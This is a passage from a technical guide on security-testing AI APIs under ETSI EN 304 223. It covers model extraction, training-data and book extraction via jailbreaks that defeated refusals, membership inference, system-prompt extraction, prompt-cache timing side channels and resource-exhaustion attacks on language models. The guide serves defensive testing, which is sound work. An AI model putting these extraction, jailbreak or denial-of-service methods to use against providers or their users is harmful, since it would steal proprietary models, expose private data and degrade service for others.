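Rounding the scores to two decimals barely hinders the attack. Rounding to one decimal weakens it, but the attacker can send more than four payments and choose the parameters that best fit all the rounded scores. Tramèr and colleagues found a similar pattern for softmax models, which extend logistic regression to several categories. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did far better than attacks that used only the predicted category.

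ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) goes further and suggests that the fraud-detection company replace explicit results with categorical risk levels. For example, the API could return "low" for scores below 0.2, "high" for scores above 0.6, and "medium" in between. The attacker would no longer get an equation from each answer, but could still find the amount at which the risk level changes by repeatedly halving the range. For amounts up to €1,000, in whole cents, this takes 17 queries.

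In the example, the band for a domestic card with no recent payments changes from low to medium at €403.43. One recent payment lowers that amount by €175, and a foreign card lowers it by €275. The attacker finds these values with three searches and uses a fourth to find that medium changes to high at €851.37. After 68 queries, the attacker can predict the band for any payment and so has a functionally equal copy of the API, but doesn't know the exact parameters. If the documentation also gives the thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6, the attacker can calculate the parameters too.

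The risk bands made the attack take 17 times longer, about a minute in this case. Tramèr and colleagues tested APIs that return only a category, which should be a little harder to copy than those that return risk bands, but they didn't test risk bands.

| Model | What the API returns | Average queries | Fidelity on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Scores | 41 | 100% |
| Logistic regression | Category only | 827 | Over 99% |
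| Softmax model | Scores | 260 | 100% |
| Softmax model | Category only | 26,000 | Over 99.9% |
| Small neural network | Scores | 5,410 | Over 99.9% |
| Small neural network | Category only | 108,200 | 99.2% |

Hiding the scores multiplied the number of queries by 20 to 100. At 60 queries a minute, the 108,200 queries for the neural network take 30 hours, which is still not long for a competitor. But these networks had only 20 hidden units, and a larger model would presumably take more queries.

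Decision trees need a different attack because their scores don't change smoothly. A tree sorts each input into one of a limited number of end points, called leaves, and gives every input in a leaf the same score. Tramèr and colleagues used the score to identify the leaf, then changed one feature at a time to find where the input moved to another leaf. They copied a credit-scoring tree exactly with 1,150 queries. Rounding the scores works better as a defence here because different leaves start to share a score. For most of the classification trees they tested, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack.

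Fraud models often combine many trees. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that these combinations are harder to extract, but they didn't test any. The laboratory could try retraining, the approach behind the "category only" rows. It would send payments, train a new model on the answers, then send the payments the new model is least certain about, and repeat until the query budget runs out. But Tramèr and colleagues didn't expect retraining to work well on decision trees and didn't test it there. So if retraining produces a poor copy of a tree-based fraud model, that is only weak evidence that the model is hard to copy.

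### The hidden size of a language model

Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer, or its size, from five of OpenAI's commercial models. They saw no obvious way to recover more than one layer of a large language model's billions of parameters.

To choose the next token, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. It first produces a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden state, and then multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the final layer. The length of the hidden state is the model's hidden size. For example, the smallest model in Meta's LLaMA family has a hidden size of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

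In a toy model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden size of two, each answer starts as a list of five logits, and every list is a mixture of the same two columns of the matrix. After two different prompts, the attacker can write the list for any other prompt as a combination of the first two lists, so there are never more than two independent lists. The number of independent lists is called the rank, and here it equals the hidden size.

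The logits for many prompts form a matrix Q = W × H, where W is the final layer and H holds the hidden states. The rank of Q can't be greater than the hidden size, and almost always equals it when there are enough varied prompts.

Rounding errors blur the rank, so Carlini and colleagues measured how strongly the lists vary in each independent direction and looked for a sudden drop. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the drop appeared once they had slightly more than 2,048 full lists. Their estimate was within one of the documented size for five of six open models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions but uses only 757 of them.

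Commercial endpoints don't return full lists of logits, but at the time some returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. They also let customers raise or lower the chance of chosen tokens through a setting called logit bias. By raising a few tokens at a time into the top five, a customer could work out their logits relative to one another, getting four logits per query. The customer needed logits for only slightly more tokens than the hidden size. For a hidden size of 2,048, the basic version of the method takes about 1.1 million queries.

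| OpenAI model | Hidden size recovered | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI permitted the experiment, confirmed that all five sizes were correct, and asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the sizes of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) independently found the same weakness and estimated the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, from queries costing less than $1,000.

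The dollar figures make the attack look easier than it would be under a strict rate limit. Finding the size alone took up to 40 million queries for each of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models, which would take a single account about 15 months at 60 queries a minute.

The stolen layer is also a small part of a model. In the smallest LLaMA model, it would be about 131 million of the seven billion parameters, or 2%. The attacker may recover only a scrambled version of it, which would produce the same outputs if the rest of the model were scrambled to match. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the layer has no immediate practical use, but the hidden size is a useful clue to the total number of parameters, which most AI companies keep secret.

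After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggest several ways to do this, such as removing logit bias or refusing requests that combine it with log-probabilities. Removing only the log-probabilities would not be enough, because they also recovered logits without them, by watching which token the model chose as they adjusted the bias. This took about 15 times as many queries per logit.

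They also suggest that the developer add fake dimensions to the final layer as a decoy, so that the model seems wider than it is. This made GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions look like 1,024. The decoy hides the true width but doesn't change how much information each answer contains.

Later theoretical work has moved from stealing one layer to stealing whole models. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) examines whether an efficient algorithm can do this through queries for a simplified class of language models, which includes the hidden Markov models used in early language processing. These are much simpler than a commercial model, so the work is of little direct use to someone testing an endpoint today.

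A developer can run the hidden-size test on its own endpoint fairly easily because it already knows the true size. The tester uses only the options customers have, collects as many logits as the query budget allows, and checks whether the sudden drop appears at that size. If it does, the endpoint reveals a non-public aspect of the model, which provision 5.2.5-4 is meant to prevent.

### Distillation

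Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another. It needs only the endpoint's answers, so it is the most realistic way to copy a language model well enough to compete with it. Carlini and colleagues left open whether their attack adds to the threat from distillation.

A tester can measure the threat in five steps:

1. Fix a query budget, for example the number of requests that one account could send in a month.
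2. Choose a student, ideally the open model that a competitor would be most likely to start from.
3. Train one copy of the student on the endpoint's answers, and a second copy on answers to the same prompts from a source that anyone can use, such as another open model.
4. Give both students and the original a set of held-out tasks that were not in the training prompts.
5. Report the task accuracy of all three, and the fidelity of each student to the original.

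The second student is needed as a control because almost any extra training helps. Without a control, the tester would credit the endpoint with gains that a competitor could have made anyway. The invented results below are for an LLM platform that returns its reasoning along with each answer. The original model gets 80% of the held-out tasks right, and the student gets 52% before any training.

| Task accuracy after training | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
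|---|---|---|---|
| Control, trained on freely available answers | 54% | 58% | 61% |
| Student trained on the endpoint's answers | 57% | 66% | 70% |
| Gain from the endpoint, in percentage points | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Gain per 1,000 queries | 3 | 0.8 | 0.09 |

With 10,000 queries, the student improved by 14 points, but only eight of those points came from the endpoint. The gain per query also fell steeply as the query budget grew, so a figure for it means little unless the budget is also given. The same happens with classifiers. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' tests on a neural network, the first 4,450 queries brought fidelity to 99.89%, and another 6,675 raised it only to 99.96%.

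The gain per query also depends on the student model and how the attacker chooses the prompts. A strong student has less to learn than a weak one, but it may learn faster from each answer. Open models keep improving, so the laboratory should run the test with a current student rather than rely on published gains for older ones.

Fidelity is harder to measure on a language model than on a classifier, because two good answers rarely use the same words. The tester can use tasks with short answers, such as multiple-choice questions, and count how often the student and the original agree. The original may also answer the same question differently each time it is asked. If it repeats its answer only 93% of the time, a perfect copy would match it about 93% of the time, and the tester should report that figure as the ceiling.

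Agreement on wrong answers is especially informative, because any two competent models will agree on most easy questions, but a student that makes the same unusual mistakes as the original has probably learned them from it. Testers compare the student with the control here too.

A successful test leaves the laboratory with a working copy of the customer's model. A test contract should require the laboratory to delete that copy afterwards, as Carlini and colleagues did with the data from their attack.

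### Turning provision 5.2.5-4 into checks

ETSI suggests in its guidance on provision 5.2.5-4 that experts review the outputs for anything that could reveal the model's internal structure. For the LLM platform, it recommends testing whether responses disclose memorised training data or hint at the model's weights. The guidance doesn't mention log-probabilities or reasoning traces (the model's working before it answers), so the tester has to list the output fields to check.

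| Field or option | What it adds to a copy |
|---|---|
| Category or risk band | Little per answer, but enough to copy a simple model |
| Score with several decimals | One equation per query for logistic regression, and a way to recognise the leaves of a decision tree |
| Contribution of each feature to the score | The weights of a simple model, almost directly |
| Scores for incomplete inputs | Fewer queries: one tree took 29,609 with them and 101,057 without |
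| Generated text | Enough for distillation |
| Log-probabilities | The model's second and third choices as well as its first, and part of what an attacker needs to find the hidden size |
| Logit bias and similar settings | Control over which tokens' logits an attacker can work out |
| Reasoning traces | Intermediate steps for a student to imitate |

Feature contributions can reveal more about the model than the score does. If the three-feature fraud API reports that the amount added 2.4 to the log-odds of a €600 payment, the attacker divides 2.4 by six and gets w1 from a single query. If the company's own reviewers see such explanations, the laboratory should check that the API doesn't also return them to customers.

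The laboratory first lists everything the API returns. It calls every version with every option switched on, records each field returned, including those in error messages and partial answers, and compares the list with the documentation. In tests on decision trees, the service BigML returned a list of the features that the tree had used for each input, which made the trees easier to copy.

The second check covers combinations of settings. Log-probabilities and logit bias each look harmless alone, but the attack on OpenAI's models was cheap because customers could use both at once. Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings, such as the one that controls the randomness of the output, may also leak logits over a series of queries.

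The third check measures how much each field in the endpoint's answers helps the student. The laboratory trains the student again with the same prompts and budget, but without the field. Suppose that in the invented example above, a student trained on 10,000 answers without the reasoning traces reaches 61% instead of 66%. The traces then account for five of the eight points gained from the endpoint. The company can decide whether honest customers value the traces enough to justify making the model easier to copy.

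ETSI sets no limit for any of this, so the company should commit to one before the test. Suppose it promises that 10,000 answers will give a student no more than four points over the control. With 2,000 held-out tasks, the margin of error on the difference between the two students is about three points. A gain of eight points is therefore a FAIL. Without the traces, the measured gain is three points, but the true gain could be anywhere from zero to six, so the result is INCONCLUSIVE. The laboratory could add more tasks to narrow the margin. It should also train each student more than once, because two training runs on the same data can give different results.

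The company has to reconsider extraction whenever it changes what the API returns. Provision 5.4.1-2 recommends new security testing after a major update, but a company could easily regard one extra output field as minor. Provision 5.1.3-1.1 is stricter and requires Developers and System Operators to carry out threat modelling and risk management for any security risks that arise when they add or update a setting or configuration option. That would cover an option like logit bias, and the laboratory can ask to see the analysis.

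## How is it tested whether the API leaks training data, instructions or other customers' inputs?

An endpoint that protects its model can still leak other people's data. The training data may include private letters, the operator's instructions may include a password, and other customers' prompts pass through the same servers.

In ETSI EN 304 223, provision 5.2.5-4 covers the training data as well as the model, and provision 5.1.3-1 recommends that threat modelling address membership inference. Neither mentions customers' prompts, but provision 5.2.1-4 probably covers them, because it requires Developers and System Operators to protect "sensitive data" against unauthorised access and names training data only as an example.

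### Memorised training data

Language models memorise parts of their training text, and a customer with the right prompt can sometimes get a passage back word for word.

A developer can plant canaries, marked records that exist nowhere else, in the data before training. Suppose the platform invents 150 support tickets that each end in nine random digits. It plants 50 once each and another 50 a hundred times each, and keeps the remaining 50 out as a control. After training, testers prompt the model with the start of each ticket and count how often it supplies the right digits. The chance of guessing all nine digits is one in a billion, so even one correct completion is strong evidence of memorisation. If the model completes a control ticket, the list has probably got into the data by accident.

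If the model completes none of the 50 tickets that were each planted once in the training data, the rule of three implies that up to about 6% of similar records could still be extractable with those prompts. Real records may be easier or harder to memorise than random digits. Only the developer can run this test, and it must decide to do so before training.

The alternative is to compare outputs with a known body of text. Researchers usually take 100 tokens of training data, give the model the first 50 and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. This mostly fails on chatbots, which are trained to converse rather than to continue a text, so passing the test is little evidence that a chatbot doesn't leak training data.

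*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes a way round this on ChatGPT. When asked to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, ChatGPT did so several hundred times, then began producing other text. Most of this was nonsense, but a small fraction came directly from the training data. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), ChatGPT emitted training data 150 times more often under this attack than in normal use.

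Ordinary prompts are therefore a poor test. If 3,000 of them produce no match, the true rate is probably below 0.1%, but an attack that raised that rate 150-fold could still succeed on up to 15% of queries.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. If that worked, they kept asking for more without supplying further text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so they used the Best-of-N attack, sending up to 10,000 altered requests until the model complied.

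The researchers counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, because shorter matches can occur by chance. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter book.

| Model | Altered requests needed | Requests to continue | Cost of continuing | Share of book recovered | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
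| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 171 | $2.44 | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | None | 52 | $8.16 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 4.0% | 821 words |

Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank them. Newer models have since replaced all four. As a control, they tried a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and none could continue it.

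The 4% figure for GPT-4.1 probably understates how much the model memorised. The model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, but the researchers found that starting again from later chapters could extract more text. A refusal shows that a safeguard worked on that request, but the model may still contain the text.

Exact matching also misses many passages that a model reproduces with small changes. In one example in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the exact continuation of a passage had a measured probability of zero, while versions within five small edits of it had a combined probability of 86%. A report should therefore give the number of distinct near-verbatim passages, the minimum length counted and the number of queries.

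An outsider with an API key can run the book test if they already have the text, since a long match is good evidence that the text was in the training data. Only the developer can compare every output with the whole training set, including private records.

### Membership inference

The fraud API returns only a score, so it cannot output a training record. It may still be vulnerable to membership inference. If the company trained its model on confirmed frauds, an attacker who found out that a payment was in the training data could learn that the cardholder had been a victim.

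The attack works because models are often more confident about records they were trained on. In a strong version, the attacker trains many reference models, some with the record and some without. Suppose the models trained on a certain payment typically give it a fraud score of 0.97, and the others give it 0.80. If the company's model returns 0.96, the payment was probably in its training data.

Average accuracy is a bad way to report the results. The table compares two hypothetical attacks on 10,000 members (records from the training data) and 10,000 non-members.

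| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 6,000 | 200 |
| Non-members flagged | 4,000 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 51% |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 95% |
| Share of flags that are right if 1 record in 100 is a member | 1.5% | 17% |

Attack A is more accurate, but its flags are right only slightly more than half the time. Attack B misses 98% of members, but its flags are nearly always right. A test report would give B's result as a true-positive rate of 2% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Guessing at the same false-positive rate would find 0.1% of members, so B finds 20 times as many.

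The table has its last row because an attacker's starting list is seldom half members. When members are rare, even B's ten false alarms per 10,000 non-members are too many, and the tester should look at lower false-positive rates. Measuring those rates takes a large sample, because a single false alarm among 1,000 non-members makes the rate 0.1%.

The evidence on language models is mixed. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran one of the strongest known attacks on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and trained their reference models on over 20 billion tokens of web text. The attack worked, but in practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7. AUC is the chance that an attack ranks a random text from the training data above a random text that wasn't in it, so guessing scores 0.5.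 Attacks that save compute by skipping the reference models performed close to random guessing.

Commercial models are far larger than these, and few people could afford to train reference models for them, so it is unclear whether the same limits apply. The AUC is also an average, so it can be low even when a few unusual records are badly exposed, as with attack B. For strongly memorised text, the extraction test already shows that the text was in the training data, because a model can only reproduce word for word what it was trained on.

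The fraud company can run the strong test much more easily than the LLM platform because its model is small. It could train 100 copies, each on a random half of its records, and compare each record's scores from the copies trained on it with its scores from the other copies. If the attack then does no better than guessing at a low false-positive rate, that is good evidence that this version of the model does not reveal whether those records were in its training data.

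An outsider can hardly run the test, because checking the answers requires knowing which records were in the training data. Some testers might compare texts from before and after the model's training cutoff, but older and newer texts also differ in subject and vocabulary. An attack could then score well based on these differences alone, without detecting whether a text was in the training data.

### System prompts and configuration

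A system prompt is the set of instructions an operator gives a model before the user's text. The shop's assistant might have one that sets its tone, lists its tools and defines when it may issue a refund. Users can often extract these prompts. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a study by Ogundoyin and colleagues, which found that 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs (chatbots that people build on OpenAI's platform) were vulnerable to extraction.

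Partial disclosure is hard to score. *PSM* (2025) measures it in two ways. It counts a leak when ROUGE-L recall, the share of the prompt's words that appear in the answer in the same order, is above 0.9. It also uses a judge model to check whether the answer paraphrases the whole prompt.

Suppose the shop's system prompt has 400 words, and eight of them, the ones a fraudster wants, say that the assistant may refund up to €200 without asking anyone. An answer that repeats the other 392 words scores 0.98 and counts as a leak, while one that reveals only those eight scores 0.02 and passes. The judge would probably pass the second answer too, because it doesn't preserve the meaning of the whole prompt.

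*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) similarly criticises word overlap, because repeated passages and common words can inflate it. It proposes comparing whole sentences and looking for key terms, such as those describing the assistant's identity and the limits on its behaviour. It also measures how much the extracted text helps with a further attack, such as prompt injection.

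Similarity scores need a baseline as well. In one test in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), a defended model had an exact-match score of zero and a semantic similarity score of 0.33. The second score could come from a partial leak, or just from two texts being on the same subject. To find out, a tester can score a guess written by someone who hasn't seen the system prompt.

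For the shop, a list of items works better than a single score. The tester reads the system prompt, notes what an outsider would gain from each item, and counts how many the API leaks within the query budget.

| Item in the system prompt | What an outsider gains | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and greeting | Almost nothing | System prompt |
| Names of the tools | A clue for prompt injection | System prompt, with few permissions behind each tool |
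| €200 refund limit | The amount to ask for | Order system, which should also enforce it |
| Database password | Access to every order | Server that calls the database |

The system prompt must not contain a password, because nothing guarantees that the model will keep any part of its input secret. If the server holds the password instead, the model can still request an order lookup without seeing it. To check whether the system prompt leaks, the tester can add a canary to it, such as a random code with no function, and have a script search every answer for the canary.

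Simple defences reduce leaks. In *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025), three attacks extracted between 54% and 76% of a set of synthetic system prompts from one undefended model. With any of three defences, no attack extracted more than 10%. But a filter that looks for copied text could miss a translated prompt, and adaptive attackers have beaten most published defences against prompt injection. Even if a test finds no leaks, the operator should write the system prompt as if customers could read it.

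The operator can score a prompt-extraction test exactly because it has the original system prompt. An outsider can't be sure that an extracted prompt is real, since a model may invent a plausible one, but getting the same wording in several new conversations makes it more likely to be real. ETSI recommends in provision 5.2.4-3 that Developers keep an audit log of changes to system prompts. The tester could also use this log to decide when to repeat the test.

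### Shared caches

Before a language model answers, it computes intermediate results for every token of the prompt. Many providers store these in a prompt cache and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text, so the first token arrives sooner. If customers share the cache, one of them can learn from a fast response that somebody else recently sent the same text. For example, a company that suspects a rival of having its confidential price list could send the list to the API and time the response.

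Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, turned this into a statistical test that needs two accounts and no help from the provider:

1. The "victim" account sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters.
2. The "attacker" account sends a prompt that starts with the same 4,750 letters and ends differently. The tester limits the answer to one token, so the response time is the time to first token.
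3. The attacker account also sends a completely new random prompt and times it. Nobody has sent this one before, so it can't be in the cache.
4. The tester repeats this until there are 250 times of each kind, in random order, and checks whether the two sets could have come from the same distribution.

For step 4, Gu and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For any given time, the tester works out the share of responses in each set that were at least that fast, and takes the largest gap between the two shares. If 80% of the possibly cached prompts and 20% of the new ones came back within 0.4 seconds, the gap is at least 0.6. With no cache sharing and 250 times in each set, the chance of a gap of size D or more is roughly

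e^(−250 × D²)

Gu and colleagues required the chance of a false accusation to be below one in 100 million, which takes a gap of about 0.27.

Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and early October 2024, at a cost of up to $8.44 per test. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between all customers for at least one model. OpenAI was among the seven because of a model that turns text into numbers for search. The chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared a cache only within each customer's organisation, as both companies' documentation said. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them.

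The audit's timing test also missed DeepSeek's cache, even though DeepSeek reported in each response how many tokens came from it. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) explains that the strength of the timing signal depends on the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the load on the system and the hardware, although Gu and colleagues saw no clear effect of model size. A timing test that finds nothing therefore shows only that any signal was too weak to detect on that day, with prompts of that length.

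The reported token counts allow a simpler test. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses four requests from two accounts, here called Alice and Bob. The table shows the number of cached tokens for three possible outcomes when the reused text is 1,408 tokens long.

| Request | Shared cache | Separate caches | No usable cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice sends a long random prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
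| Bob sends the same prompt | 1,408 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice sends it again | 1,408 | 1,408 | 0 |
| Bob sends an unrelated prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdict | FAIL | PASS | INCONCLUSIVE |

Without Alice's second request, a tester could mistake a cache that never worked for one that keeps customers apart. The middle column can still be misread. If Alice's first request was not cached, Bob's may have been, and Alice's second request may then have read Bob's entry from a shared cache. Repeating the test several times and swapping the roles would usually expose this.

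A provider can also pass the test while a service that uses it fails. OpenRouter is a gateway that forwards its customers' requests to many providers. By default it uses its own credentials, so each provider treats all of those customers as one organisation. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025. All three kept accounts apart when called directly but showed some sharing between accounts through OpenRouter. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider credentials.

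About eight months later, Sun and colleagues looked at 28 widely used models on OpenRouter. They found at least one leaking route for 12 of them. One tested clean, 11 gave inconclusive results and four were not tested. The shop should therefore test the exact route its assistant uses.

How much an attacker can read this way is less certain. Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct an unknown prompt word by word, partly because each guess enters the cache and spoils later measurements. Sun and colleagues recovered eight consecutive words on one live route, but each word came from a list of only four. An attacker can much more easily confirm a text they already have. With a leaked system prompt, for example, a cache hit suggests that somebody is using it.

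Giving each customer a separate cache removes the leak, but customers then can't reuse cached text that their prompts have in common. Sun and colleagues estimate that sharing the cache only for the public part of a prompt, such as a coding tool's standard instructions, would raise costs by 1.7% to 2.5%.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

Someone who can watch a customer's network connection, such as the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, can learn about the customer's inputs without having an account. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the packets, which vary with the text when an endpoint sends its answer piece by piece. *Whisper Leak* (2025) uses these patterns to infer the topic of a prompt, and reports that this works even when providers send several tokens together. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) argues that such leaks are a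 by-product of efficient systems rather than a flaw in the encryption.

To test for this, a laboratory can record its own traffic while it sends many questions on one sensitive topic and many more on other topics. It then trains a classifier on the packet sizes and times and tests the classifier on new recordings. The sensitive topic will be rare in real traffic, so the laboratory should again report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate.

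*NetEcho* (2025) examines seven common ways of connecting an application to a model and finds that they expose different traces. A test that finds no leak in the LLM platform's API therefore doesn't rule out one on the shop's website, which may send the same answer to the customer in different packets.

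## How is an endpoint tested for denial of service?

Unlike the tests so far, which check the answers an attacker gets, a denial-of-service test measures the service other customers get during an attack. EN 304 223 never mentions denial of service, so the tester has to choose what to measure, and the choice depends on how a server runs a language model.

### Why two requests of the same size can differ in cost

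The model server first reads the whole prompt, processing many tokens at once, then generates the answer with a separate pass through the model for each token. Writing a thousand tokens therefore takes much more computing time than reading a thousand.

To avoid rereading everything at each step, the server keeps the same intermediate results that a prompt cache stores, for the answer so far as well as for the prompt. This working store, the key-value cache, has to fit in the processor's fast memory, and it grows with every token. The smallest LLaMA model has 32 layers and stores two lists of 4,096 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes per number:

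2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 524,288 bytes

That is about half a megabyte per token, or 4.2 GB for 8,000 tokens. A processor with 40 GB free after loading a model of this shape can hold about 150 requests of 500 tokens each, but only nine of 8,000 tokens each. Many newer models need less memory per token, but their caches still grow with the length of the text.

A server processes requests in batches. At each step, it generates one token for every request in the batch, and when a request finishes, a waiting one takes its place. If long requests have filled the memory, new ones wait, and their time to first token rises. Some servers make room by discarding a running request's cache and recomputing it later, which adds work when the server is already short of memory.

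Suppose two customers each send a 200-byte question. One asks for the name of a capital city and gets a word, while the other asks for a detailed business plan and gets 8,000 tokens. The two requests look the same on the network. At 50 tokens a second, the business plan occupies its place in the batch for 160 seconds, while the one-word answer takes a fraction of a second.

The fraud model makes one pass per payment, so the number of requests is a fair measure of its load unless the work per payment varies. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks on availability, lists "early exits" among the designs in which the amount of computation depends on the input. The work would also vary if the fraud company saved money by sending only unclear payments to a larger model. A customer who submitted only unclear payments would then use more computation per request than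 other customers.

### Floods, costly requests, crashes and bills

| Attack | What the attacker sends | What the customers or the provider notice |
|---|---|---|
| Flood | Very many requests, whatever they contain | The network or the gateway can't keep up |
| Resource exhaustion | Fewer requests, each costly to process | Slow answers and long queues, although traffic looks normal |
| Crash | Perhaps a single request that triggers a bug | The server stops until someone restarts it |
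| Runaway bill | Costly requests that somebody else pays for | The service keeps working and the invoice grows |

Floods are the best understood of these attacks, and a provider can often rely on its cloud host to protect against them. That protection does little against the other attacks, because they can involve much less traffic.

OWASP groups most of this under one entry in its list of risks for language-model applications. The 2023 list called it "Model Denial of Service", the term Sotiropoulos uses. Sauter says in *Beyond DoS* that the 2025 list replaced this with "Unbounded Consumption", which OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* defines as letting users run excessive and uncontrolled inferences. The 2026 list, published in August, moved the entry from tenth place to sixth and, according to the security company Invicti, reframed it around cost asymmetry and reasoning models.

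The 2025 entry also covers model extraction, because it too relies on unlimited queries. A tester should test for extraction and denial of service separately, since an attacker can copy a model slowly enough to avoid delaying other customers.

Runaway bills mostly threaten the companies that build on a platform. Suppose the LLM platform charges €10 per million output tokens, and a visitor to the shop's website gets the assistant to write 60 answers of 8,000 tokens a minute. The shop then pays €4.80 a minute, or €6,912 a day. If the platform protected itself with a quota of 40,000 tokens a minute, the shop would pay at most €576 a day, but five long answers would use up its allowance for the minute. Its other customers would then get errors, unless the shop also limited each visitor.

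### Three keys or thirty

Suppose the LLM platform can write 20,000 output tokens a second in total. Each key may send 60 requests a minute, and an answer may have up to 8,000 tokens. One key can then demand

60 × 8,000 = 480,000 tokens a minute, or 8,000 a second

Three API keys can request 24,000 tokens a second, more than the platform can produce, without exceeding any limit. A quota of 40,000 output tokens a minute would limit each key to 667 tokens a second, so it would take 30 keys to use the platform's full capacity.

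Both figures assume that nobody else is using the platform. If honest customers already need 12,000 tokens a second, one key without a quota can use all the remaining capacity, as can 12 keys that each have a quota.

Memory may run out earlier. At 50 tokens a second, each long answer takes 160 seconds, so if one key is used to send one request a second, 160 requests are soon in progress. On average they are half finished and hold about 4,000 tokens each. At about half a megabyte of cache per token, they take up about 335 GB, more than eight processors with 40 GB free each can hold. A cap of ten requests in progress would limit the key to 500 tokens a second. The tester therefore needs to record memory use and requests in progress as well as tokens per second.

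At €10 per million tokens, using all of the platform's capacity would cost an attacker about €17,000 a day, so attackers are more likely to use stolen keys or free trial accounts.

### Inputs that make a model work longer

The calculation above doesn't depend on specially crafted prompts, because a customer can ask for long texts. Research on inputs that use a lot of compute matters more when that doesn't work, for example because the assistant only discusses orders or a filter flags customers who keep asking for very long answers.

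In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, inputs designed to make a neural network use as much time and energy as possible. *The State of AI Ethics Report* (October 2020) quotes their observation that inputs "of the same size" can use very different amounts of both. One reason is that some hardware skips calculations with zeros, so an input that activates more of the network takes more time and energy. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), sponge examples raised energy use and delay about 30-fold on language models whose internals the researchers could see. On a commercial translation service, which they could only query, a single input raised the response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

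A language model stops writing when it produces a special end token, and many attacks try to delay that token. *ThinkTrap* (2025) does this on commercial services without access to the model's internals, by estimating which changes to a prompt lengthen the output and searching in that direction. Reasoning models also write text to work through a problem before answering. Attacks can lengthen this text too, and customers often can't see it.

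| Attack | Reported effect | Measured as |
|---|---|---|
| Sponge examples (2020) | About 30 times | Energy and delay |
| AutoDoS | More than 250 times | Response delay |
| ReasoningBomb | 6 to 7 times, 18,759 tokens on average | Output length against harmless queries |
| OverThink, one decoy for any text | Up to 46 times | Overhead in reasoning |
| OverThink, decoy adapted to the text | Up to 7.8 times | Overhead in reasoning |

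The figures for the last three attacks come from *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*. They can't be used to rank the attacks, because one is an average, others are maxima, and delay depends on how busy the server was. For the same reason, a test report that gives only a multiplier is hard to interpret. The number of tokens is more useful to a provider, who can compare it with the platform's capacity.

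The two figures for ReasoningBomb imply that a harmless query produced about 2,700 to 3,100 tokens. If the LLM platform counts hidden reasoning towards its cap of 8,000 tokens, it would cut the attack off at roughly three times the normal length. If the cap applies only to the visible answer, the attack keeps its full effect. The tester should check whether hidden reasoning counts towards the cap and towards the token quota.

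OverThink is harder to limit because it reaches the model in the same way as an indirect prompt injection, and the attacker needs no account. The attacker puts decoy problems into public content, such as a web page, and the model works on them when it reads the page for another user. The final answer is still correct, so that user has no reason to report a problem. When the laboratory tests the shop's assistant with hostile emails, it should log the tokens per request along with any forbidden actions.

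*ReasoningBomb* (2026) notes that several earlier methods produce gibberish prompts, which are easy to filter because a language model assigns them very low probability. Others need long prompts, which cost the attacker more per token of output. A filter that stops only gibberish will therefore do well against older published prompts and badly against newer ones, much like the prompt injection defences that held only against fixed lists of attacks.

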